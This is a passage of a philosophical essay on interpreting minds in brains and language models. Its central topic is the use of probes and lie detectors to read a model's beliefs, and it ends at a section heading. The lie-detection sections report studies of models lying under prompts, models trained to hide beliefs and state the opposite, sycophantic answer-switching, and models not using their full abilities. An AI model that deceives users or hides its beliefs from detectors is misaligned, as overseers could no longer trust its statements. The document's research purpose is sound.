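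This works well as long as each side keeps to its own questions, but some questions belong to both. Suppose a doctor asks a patient who cannot move or speak to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine walking through her house. Each time, he sees the pattern of brain activity that healthy people show when they imagine the same thing. Her brain activity is evidence about whether she understands him. Dewhurst could say that she still has the disposition to imagine things on request. But the doctor is using evidence from one of Dewhurst's two domains to answer a question in the other, so people need some agreement about what it counts as evidence for.

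Gessell is an *instrumentalist* about mental categories. He treats them as more or less useful tools and doubts that any list of them is the true one. In his story, Hermann's colleagues want more than brain scans, so Hermann also confirms Kant's whole system with behavioural experiments. Gessell concludes that evidence for a theory within one system of concepts isn't evidence for the system. He also thinks that researchers can't get the names of categories from brain data alone. For example, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to find networks in hundreds of scans. It found four, which they labelled "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual" because they already knew of similar networks from earlier studies.

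Gessell is right about the labels, but Hermann succeeds with behaviour only because Gessell wrote the story that way. Nobody knows whether Kant's categories would predict how people behave in new tasks as well as the current categories do. If they did much worse, we would have a reason beyond habit to prefer the current list. Instrumentalism also doesn't suit every purpose, since a jury wants to know whether the witness is a liar, not whether it would be useful to describe the witness as one.

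Gessell doubts the list of mental categories, and the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta also questions the descriptions of the brain that neuroscientists compare with it. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, she warns against forgetting what a simplified model leaves out, a mistake that A. N. Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Her example is the artificial neural networks that researchers use to explain how people recognise objects. Using these networks encourages researchers to notice what brains share with computers and to treat everything else about living cells as mere support.

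*Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (Burnston, 2024) describes the theory behind this warning. On this theory, neuroscientists learn about the brain roughly as we learn about an object by handling it for some purpose. They find patterns that other laboratories can reproduce, but the patterns partly result from the handling. One of Chirimuuta's examples is the "simple cell" in the visual system, which supposedly responds to a fixed feature in a fixed place. Critics complained that researchers had discovered such cells mainly in anaesthetised or inactive animals.

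If Chirimuuta is right, both the concept and the description of the brain process can be adjusted, because a "brain process" is already a simplification that someone chose. In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis reports Zoe Drayson's objection that practical aims may explain how scientists come to know something without making it any less true. Similarly, a hiking map leaves out sewers because hikers don't need them, but the paths it shows are still there. Burnston adds that Chirimuuta states flatly that the brain is not a computer, though by her own account she could say this only from within some other simplification. Her warning still holds despite both objections, because a true but partial description can mislead someone who forgets that it is partial.

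### Votes and mistakes

Giving everyone an equal vote on every question would be absurd. Ordinary people have no special insight into what the parietal cortex does, and a majority vote can't determine whether it keeps a running total. Neuroscientists can't discover what a court should mean by "lie", either. Ordinary speakers and the institutions they rely on should have the main say over which question they want answered. Philosophers can point out when a definition is inconsistent or covers cases nobody intended. Neuroscientists can find out whether anything in the brain fits the definition, and tell the others when nothing does.

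This division of labour matters for a Dutch law that lets courts try suspects up to the age of 22 under juvenile criminal law. Francken and Slors introduce an article in which Stephan Schleim examines the neuroscientific studies behind the law and concludes that they support neither the age limit nor the claimed causal link between brain and behaviour. Neuroscientists should have the last word on these factual questions. But even perfect evidence that brains mature until 23 would not settle how far immaturity excuses a crime.

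People who have agreed on an interpretation can still find that it doesn't work, so agreement alone doesn't make an interpretation acceptable. *Philosophical tools to understand conceptual development in neuroscience* (2024) starts from the fact that some new concepts change how neuroscientists understand the brain and others don't. Francken and Slors mention mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in the early 1990s. Some philosophers and neuroscientists took them as evidence that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. According to Francken and Slors, that interpretation lasted no more than ten years.

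For the lying experiment, we can say in advance what would count against calling the signal "lying". If the signal marks lying in the sense that matters to a court, it should also appear when people choose to deceive someone, and it should be absent when they reluctantly give a true answer. If it appears just as strongly when they follow an arbitrary rule about green squares, then "lying" is the wrong word for it, even if everyone has agreed to use it.

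## Belief in language models

Davidson's linguist had to rely on what a speaker said and did. In 1974 Lewis imagined a better-informed interpreter, who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but the engineers who run a neural network can look up every weight and activation. Chalmers proposes using this information to solve Lewis's problem for machines, a project he calls *propositional interpretability* because it explains what a network does in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

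The ideal result would be a *thought log*, a running list of everything the network believes, wants or supposes. Chalmers sketches part of one for a chess-playing system that has the goal of winning, judges with a *credence* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A complete log would be endless, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers suggests that a log could cover only the judgments active at the time, or only the most important attitudes.

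### From concepts to beliefs

Researchers can already produce something a little like a thought log by training a sparse autoencoder on a language model and listing the autoencoder's active units after each word. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any moment. One unit responded mainly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

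That list would contain concepts but not propositions. If the units for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a network given text about Greg in Italy and Anna in Spain might represent all four concepts without representing who lives where. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to test which name the network had linked to which country. This let them read off whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only in small made-up worlds and for kinds of facts they had chosen in advance.

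Knowing what a network's state represents isn't enough to show that the state is a belief. A network that represents a war breaking out might believe that this has happened, have it as a goal, or suppose it in order to work out what would follow.

Chalmers notes that most theories of what mental states represent rely on two kinds of evidence, *information* (what a state correlates with) and *use* (what the state goes on to do). Probes provide the first kind and interventions the second. He also suggests speaking of "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, so that researchers needn't first settle whether machines have minds. They would still have to say which states are belief-like and which are goal-like.

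### Four conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means that what a probe reads as the model's beliefs should mostly be true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. Researchers can test this by counting how often the probe is right about settled facts, such as which country a city is in. They can't use disputed claims such as "Humans have free will", even though they might like to know what the model thinks about them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is harder to test whether a belief is reasonable, and true beliefs do more to explain why a model succeeds.

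The second condition, coherence, requires the verdicts to be consistent with one another. A probe should give the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. It should also work for combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't accept both that it is even and that it is odd.

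Uniformity, the third condition, means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across topics. To test it, researchers could train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants or numbers. If they had to reverse the probe's direction for numbers, the model would fail the condition, because they would be using a different method for that topic.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state as a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using this state as a belief.

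Accuracy and coherence are close to the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity, but apply to a probe's readings rather than to a speaker. Use comes from the functionalist idea that a belief has a function. Uniformity has less to do with what belief is. A person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in different ways would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, without which nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject.

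They also give two reasons for looking inside the model. Economists find out what people believe by paying them to bet, but one can't pay a language model, and in 2024 its behaviour was almost entirely text. The second reason is weaker now that companies run language models as agents that carry out long tasks.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they took activations from five of the 32 layers in each of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained the probe, a small network with three hidden layers, on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives its accuracy as 71 per cent,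 compared with 53 per cent when the model was shown five examples and asked whether a sentence was true. The activations seemed to contain information about truth that the model's answers didn't fully reflect.

The probes' original data contained only affirmative statements, like "Penguins can fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested such probes on LLaMA 30b and found that they fail on negated sentences, like "Penguins cannot fly". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes therefore met the accuracy condition on the original data but failed the coherence condition in a basic way.

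Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that relied on coherence instead of labels. It searched the activations for something that behaved consistently when a statement was negated. This method also failed to generalise. Many properties other than belief, such as being true in some imaginary world, are coherent.

Marks and Tegmark used a simpler probe and included negated sentences. They averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, then took the direction from the false average to the true one. In the toy network with a two-unit layer near the start, the activations average (4.5, 2.5) for true sentences and (2.5, 4.5) for false ones, so the truth direction is (2, −2).

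To test whether a model uses its representation of truth, researchers asked it whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. They then changed the activations along the direction thought to represent truth and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), such interventions could change whether a model treated a statement as true. But the truth direction for plain sentences about cities was different from the one for negated sentences about cities, which counts against the idea that the model represents truth in the same way across different kinds of statements.

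Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this by finding two directions instead of one. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on one side and false ones on the other. The polarity-sensitive direction does the same for plain sentences but reverses for negated ones. In a simplified version, four sentences would have these values:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
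|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | no | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences can't separate the two directions, because their values are the same there. If it weights them equally, the four sentences score 2, −2, 0 and 0, so it classifies plain sentences perfectly but does no better than chance on negated ones. If it gives the polarity-sensitive direction twice the weight, the scores are 3, −3, −1 and 1, and it gets both negated sentences wrong. A probe trained on all four can learn to use only the general direction. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier this way that was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent accurate at detecting more complex lies.

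### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity since 2025

These early results came from one or a few layers of each model, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on every layer of four models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They measured how often a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher.

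In a Llama model with 32 layers, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities classified such sentences almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. From the fourth layer to the tenth, it got almost every negated sentence wrong, but in middle layers it did well on both kinds. The balance between Bürger's two directions explains this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The model therefore seems to represent truth with this pair of directions only at an intermediate stage of its processing.

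This supports coherence, since in some layers the model represents truth separately from the presence of the word "not". But the result holds mainly for facts that the model can recall. For equations like "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", or claims about how many of five cities are in Germany, a truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes generalised worse as the number of steps increased. Instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of familiar statements and argues that what the probes detect depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to familiar ones.

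In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity more broadly, mainly on a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. The test statements were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or by common moral standards. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

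In one of these, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted *true* ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked whether statements were true would score near 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score near 1. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they tracked neither.

To test the other kind of lying, the researchers had the model answer a science question. A user who claimed, for instance, to have a doctorate in mathematics then asked the same question and said they preferred a different answer. The researchers counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. That label is questionable, because a person who deferred to a mathematician might really have changed her mind.

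A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one, so a uniform truth direction does exist in this model. But the researchers could find it reliably only by training on everything they wanted to test. This makes uniformity much less useful for Herrmann and Levinstein's purpose, which was to read a model's beliefs on subjects the probe had not been trained on.

### Does the model use the truth direction?

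Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion weights, uses a truth direction when it answers questions. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they added the direction to one of the model's layers and measured how the odds of the correct answer changed.

Directions specific to one kind of truth mostly improved the model's answers. On average they raised the log odds by 0.05, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The directions that worked for every kind of truth made the answers slightly worse, even though they looked most like a general representation of truth. They lowered the log odds by 0.07 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be only a blend, readable by a probe, of the specific directions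 the model relies on. They also point out that the general directions partly reflected flattery, which has little to do with answering factual questions.

I would be wrong to treat this as a clean test of the umbrella kind, though.

The intervention pushed the activations in the same direction for every question, whereas changing a belief means changing whether the model treats one proposition as true, without changing its other judgments. Someone who took every sentence to be true wouldn't choose better answers. But the specific directions did help under the same intervention, so the difference still needs some explanation.

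A truth signal could also be useful without functioning as a belief. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that reads two claims in a row. The network learns a truth direction, which it uses to adjust its confidence about the second claim depending on whether the first was true. This helps it predict text, because a writer who gets one fact wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. The signal then works as an estimate of the writer's reliability, and a reader can make such an estimate without letting it guide anything else she does.

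In the hardest test so far, researchers tried to establish the models' beliefs independently. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. He checked the beliefs in each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and showed that they carried over to new tasks. Earlier models trained for this purpose often failed to meet that standard, according to the abstract published by the British government's AI Security Institute, so it is hard to know what previous tests of lie detectors showed.

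Cooney compared four detectors, two of which were probes on activations. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all four did better on more capable models when a prompt gave the models a reason to lie. On the 13 trained models, both probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with an accuracy of 82 per cent averaged over lies and honest answers. It did well partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the chain of thought. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

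A probe might do well on prompted lies because it detects the effects of the prompt, whereas the trained models can lie without one. Results since 2025 support accuracy and coherence for simple facts in the right layers. They also support uniformity once researchers have trained probes on enough kinds of truth, but the evidence for use is much weaker.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Researchers choose a probe's labels, and the probe can find only what those labels describe. In the experiment on the Othello network, Kenneth Li and colleagues labelled tiles by colour and read the board with nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks. Nanda and colleagues later labelled the tiles "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is, and could then read the board with simple linear probes. Friedman and Duede cite this difference as a warning that researchers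 may project their own concepts onto a network.

A small calculation shows how a change of labels can have this effect. Suppose the network stores one number for each tile's owner, which is 1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and another number for the turn, which is 1 for black and −1 for white:

| Tile | Turn | Owner number | Turn number | Owner × turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
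| black | black's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| black | white's | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| white | black's | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| white | white's | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The colour is the product of the two numbers, so a nonlinear probe that multiplies them can read it perfectly. No linear probe can do this, because it scores each tile with a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant k, and it would have to give both black tiles a positive score and both white tiles a negative one. When we add the scores of the two black tiles, the weighted numbers cancel and leave 2k. The same happens with the two white tiles, so 2k would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can still read "mine" or "yours", which requires only the owner number.

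Someone who had tried only linear probes for colours would have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. The choice of concept therefore affected what the researchers found. But, as with alignment maps, which labels worked depended on the network, not on the researchers.

The word "mine" also implies more than the result supports. The network predicts legal moves for both players in turn, so it has no side of its own. "Belongs to whoever moves next" fits the same labels without suggesting that the network thinks of itself as a player. Experimental evidence favoured ownership over colour, but it can't determine which of these two names for ownership to use. Francken and Slors expect people to negotiate choices of this sort.

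### Belief, acceptance and common opinion

The label "true" might be as misleading as the label "black". To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and nearly all such statements are also widely believed, easy to look up and accepted by experts. A probe that detected any of these properties would get almost the same score as one that detected truth. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this problem, as do Friedman and Duede.

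Common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false, are not enough to show whether a probe detects a model's beliefs or common opinion. If a probe classifies the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains as true, it may be detecting common opinion, or the model may have picked up the misconception and really believe it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need a proposition on which the model's belief differs from common opinion, and they need to know this without relying on the probe. Cooney's trained models are an attempt to provide such cases.

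Friedman and Duede's second objection is that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*. The philosopher Michael Bratman used this word for treating a proposition as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a woman planning an outdoor wedding might think the day will probably be dry but still plan on the assumption that it will rain. Her assumption guides what she does, fits with her other plans and affects many different decisions. It would therefore do quite well on coherence, uniformity and use, and if it rained, it would also be true.

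In Bratman's distinction, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across practical contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. If someone offers the woman a free tent that she can cancel at the last minute, she may stop planning for rain, but she won't change her mind about the weather. A new forecast could change that belief even if getting wet would be just as bad as before.

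Friedman and Duede conclude that probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and they prefer to study how models behave in many settings. Their objection is right about the usual experiment, in which researchers probe each statement once and in one context, but it is less convincing against probes in general. Researchers could take a probe's reading for the same proposition while they vary the stakes, and again while they vary the evidence. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, it would be behaving like belief. Designing the right prompts would be difficult, as Friedman and Duede say, but a behavioural test would need equally careful prompts.

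Role-play provides a related test. An actor who says in character that the moon landings were faked still believes that they happened, and a probe for her beliefs should keep detecting that belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially on comparisons between correct and incorrect answers from the same character. The probes may detect what the model treats as true for the moment, or only features that correlate with falsehood in the probes' training data. Either way, they haven't been shown to detect a belief that persists across roles.

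Another possibility is that the model has no such belief. Friedman and Duede mention philosophers who think even people's beliefs are *fragmented*, so a person may believe one thing at work and another at home. A language model might be an extreme case, with a different set of beliefs for each character. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer depends on the wording of the question makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief on the matter.

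### One result, three readings

Ying and colleagues found directions that separate true from false in every domain they tried, but these directions don't seem to help the model answer questions. They also found more specific directions that do help a little. Someone who wants to know whether the model believes that Paris is in France could interpret this result in three ways.

A general truth direction has the right scope for a reductionist to identify it with belief, but it doesn't seem to have the effects of a belief. The reductionist could wait for a better candidate. She could also identify beliefs about geography with one direction and beliefs about fiction with another, as Kim allowed pain to be a different state in each species.

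To an implementation theorist, a general direction that carries information but doesn't affect the model's output is like a speedometer's pointer, which shows the car's speed but doesn't control it. The specific directions are better candidates for implementing belief, even if there are many of them. The theorist would still want to know whether they play the full role of belief or only make certain answers more likely.

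An interpretivist would treat both kinds of direction as ways of measuring belief. On her view, the model believes that Paris is in France if it tells people so, books them trains to Paris through French stations and corrects those who think otherwise, whichever direction carries the information. A steering result would matter to her only if it changed how she expected the model to behave.

To distinguish between reduction, implementation and interpretation, an experimenter could train a model on an invented fact, such as that the bridge in a made-up town closed on Monday. Because the fact is invented, a probe couldn't find it by detecting common opinion. She would then give the model many tasks in which the closure matters, such as planning a delivery, advising a driver, and misleading an opponent in a game. She would vary the stakes and the evidence to rule out mere acceptance. Finally,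 she would look for an internal state that encodes the closure, change it to encode that the bridge is open, and repeat the tasks.

If reversing one state changed the model's behaviour in every task as a change of belief should, and the same kind of state did this for other facts and in other models, the reductionist would have grounds to identify belief with that kind of state. If the kind of state varied with the topic or the model but reversing it always had this effect across all the tasks, the implementation theorist could still say that the model had the belief, but the reductionist would have to give up a general identity. If the model behaved sensibly in all the tasks but no state, or manageable group of states, affected more than one of them, an interpretivist would say that the model believes the bridge is closed. An implementation theorist would deny it, for the same reason that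 she denies beliefs to Block's machine with its table of replies.

Cooney's trained models look a little like that third case, since their hidden beliefs carried over to new tasks while the probes mostly stopped detecting them. But a probe's failure to find a state is weak evidence that the state is absent. In the Othello network, linear probes couldn't read the colours of the tiles, even though the network did represent the board.

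## Agency, desire and intention in language models

An everyday explanation of what a language model does would cover both what it believes and what it wants, if it wants anything. Even a perfect probe for beliefs would supply only the first part. Companies already run language models as "agents", but calling them that doesn't show whether they are agents in the philosophers' sense.

On a *predictive* definition of agency, a system is an agent to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by ascribing goals to it, an approach Dennett calls the intentional stance. On a *mechanistic* definition, it is an agent only if something inside it represents a goal and steers its behaviour towards it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for evidence relevant to both definitions by examining language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

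### Two vacuum cleaners

Two robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock in the kitchen every evening. One plans a route using a map with the dock marked on it, and the other follows a fixed list of turns that its maker wrote for this kitchen. We can predict that both will return by assuming that they want to reach the dock, so both are agents on the predictive definition, but only the one with the map is an agent on the mechanistic definition. If its wheel jams, it still meets the mechanistic definition, because it represents the dock and tries to steer towards it. It no longer meets the predictive one, because anyone who expects it to reach the dock will be wrong.

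Moving the dock soon reveals the difference, because the machine with the list goes to the old place. A defender of the predictive definition can therefore require that the predictions hold in many situations. But a long enough list could cover every position of the dock, just as Block's machine had a reply to every remark, so observing more behaviour won't always distinguish the two machines.

A system can also acquire its list through training. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) points out that a system that learned its behaviour instead of planning it may be oblivious to the rationale an observer finds in it. Some mechanisms fall between a map and a list. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain cells in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task. On Rajcic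 and Søgaard's reading, the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself to reach it. Anyone who uses the mechanistic definition has to decide whether tracking progress is enough to meet it.

### A score for wanting cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the predictive definition into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and runs left or right. The calculation goes like this:

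1. Choose a goal to test, and give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it would be for a mouse with that goal. Getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as −1.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of success, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. The chance of an action a with utility U(a) is then P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′)), where the sum covers all the available actions. The number β measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and if β is negative it tends to avoid the cheese.
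3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

For a single choice among n actions, this gives

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(a) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over the mouse's actual choices. For longer tasks, the terms for each decision add up, and the utilities take later consequences into account.

If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is log 2, or about 0.69. The predicted chance of running towards the cheese is then also 0.8. The average of log P(a) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19.

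| How often the mouse runs towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

This is the same saving as in Dennett's picture of dots, expressed in different units. With 20 per cent noise, the best code saves 0.28 bits per dot, or 0.19 in natural logarithms. MEG therefore measures how much the goal helps us to predict the behaviour, before we subtract the length of the goal's description. It doesn't measure how badly the mouse wants the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that the avoider could be given a negative score instead.

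Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese, or if every path ends in the same black hole, random wandering looks the same as pursuing the goal. But when all n actions have the same utility, each has probability 1/n whatever β is, so MEG is 0 for any behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviours then count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is not a problem if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese can't show whether it likes cheese.

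Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem on a grid of 40 squares. They computed the best possible behaviour for rewards covering one to four squares. The more squares were rewarded, the lower the behaviour's MEG for that reward, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed higher when they searched for the goal that maximised it instead of using the original reward. The best behaviour always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted it better than the original reward did. The goal that best predicts behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one the behaviour was optimised for.

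### A goal for every behaviour

Every system has a goal if an observer may ascribe any goal to it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She invents an environment that the system might believe it is in and chooses an event there to count as success. She may ascribe that belief and that goal to the system if its behaviour would give the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment.

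McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such reading. If a system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, it even has a reading on which its actual behaviour is the *only* best one. On this reading, the system believes that doing anything else would permanently ruin its chances of success. The vacuum cleaner with the fixed list would then want to make precisely the turns on that list. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such a reading useful, but their framework doesn't rank readings. Unlimited alignment maps raise the same difficulty, because they let untrained networks count as implementing an algorithm.

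MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting researchers choose what the goal may be about and leave out the system's own actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. Researchers would have to pick something outside the text, such as whether a program the model writes for someone works.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a woman has applied for a job by email, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she has already got it. If she has, posting her certificates would earn her a second offer. If she hasn't, a phone call would get her the job. She has time to do only one and wants at least one offer, so she should phone, because the certificates would help only if she already had an offer. An observer might say that she believes her email failed, although she thinks it probably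 succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always justifiably update an ascribed belief in this way, as if the system had learned that it hadn't yet succeeded, provided the system has no limits on memory or the like.

### Wanting to get wet

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even if we know everything a person would do. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. On a rainy day, at least three combinations fit the woman with the umbrella:

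| Account of the woman | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay dry and is rational | 1 | −1 | the highest value |
| She wants to get wet and is perfectly irrational | −1 | 1 | the lowest value |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | always the umbrella |

The first two rows are a case of a general result. Let R be any reward function and p any planner, so that the person's behaviour is p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

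(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The reversed planner with the reversed rewards produces the same behaviour in every situation, so watching more of the woman's choices can't help.

The irrational account is needlessly complicated, but only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an account, and two reversals add very little to that length, however complicated the person is. The account in terms of habit is a bigger problem. A realistic account of someone's desires must also include her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine and for chocolate. An account that lists only her behaviour leaves these out, so it is probably simpler than the true one, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

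They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share such assumptions, such as Davidson's principle of charity, and use them all the time to interpret one another. The meaning of "want" may be enough to rule out the interpretation that the woman wants to get wet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A woman who is disposed to stay dry whatever the weather doesn't want to get wet in that sense. But the definition doesn't settle what a man wants if he smokes every day and says he wants to stop. He may want cigarettes more than he admits, or he may want to stop but be bad at carrying out his plans.

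Looking at the mechanism can help with cases like his. Suppose a chess program keeps losing its queen, either because it values the queen too little or because it doesn't search far enough ahead. If the values and the search are separate parts of the program, a programmer can change one at a time. If raising the queen's value makes no difference but searching two moves further saves it, the fault was in the search. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns observers who see only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out this kind of test. Even the programmer couldn't exclude the double reversal, though, because choosing the move with the most "goodness" is the same procedure as choosing the one with the least "badness".

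### Ability and effort in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method for telling these apart that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2025. Everitt's team measures the relevant abilities in controlled settings, works out how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task, and compares that with how well it does. Suppose guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time and a model could succeed 80 per cent of the time by fully using its abilities. If it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over guessing.

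Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most of them didn't make full use of their abilities. Telling the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model that does make full use of its abilities could still score low if it can do each step of a task but can't combine them. The test also uses goals assigned in the prompt, so a high score doesn't show that a model has goals of its own.

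Other researchers have looked for goals inside networks. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it had received sparse or frequent feedback during training, assuming that sparse feedback makes a network more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this approach can work. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly.

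The conclusion is too strong. Testing each network on both tasks would probably be enough to sort them correctly, and everything a network does with an input depends on its weights. The probe's failure is better evidence that raw weights are hard to read. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument that many mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a probe trained on some of them may miss the others.

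### A rhyme chosen in advance

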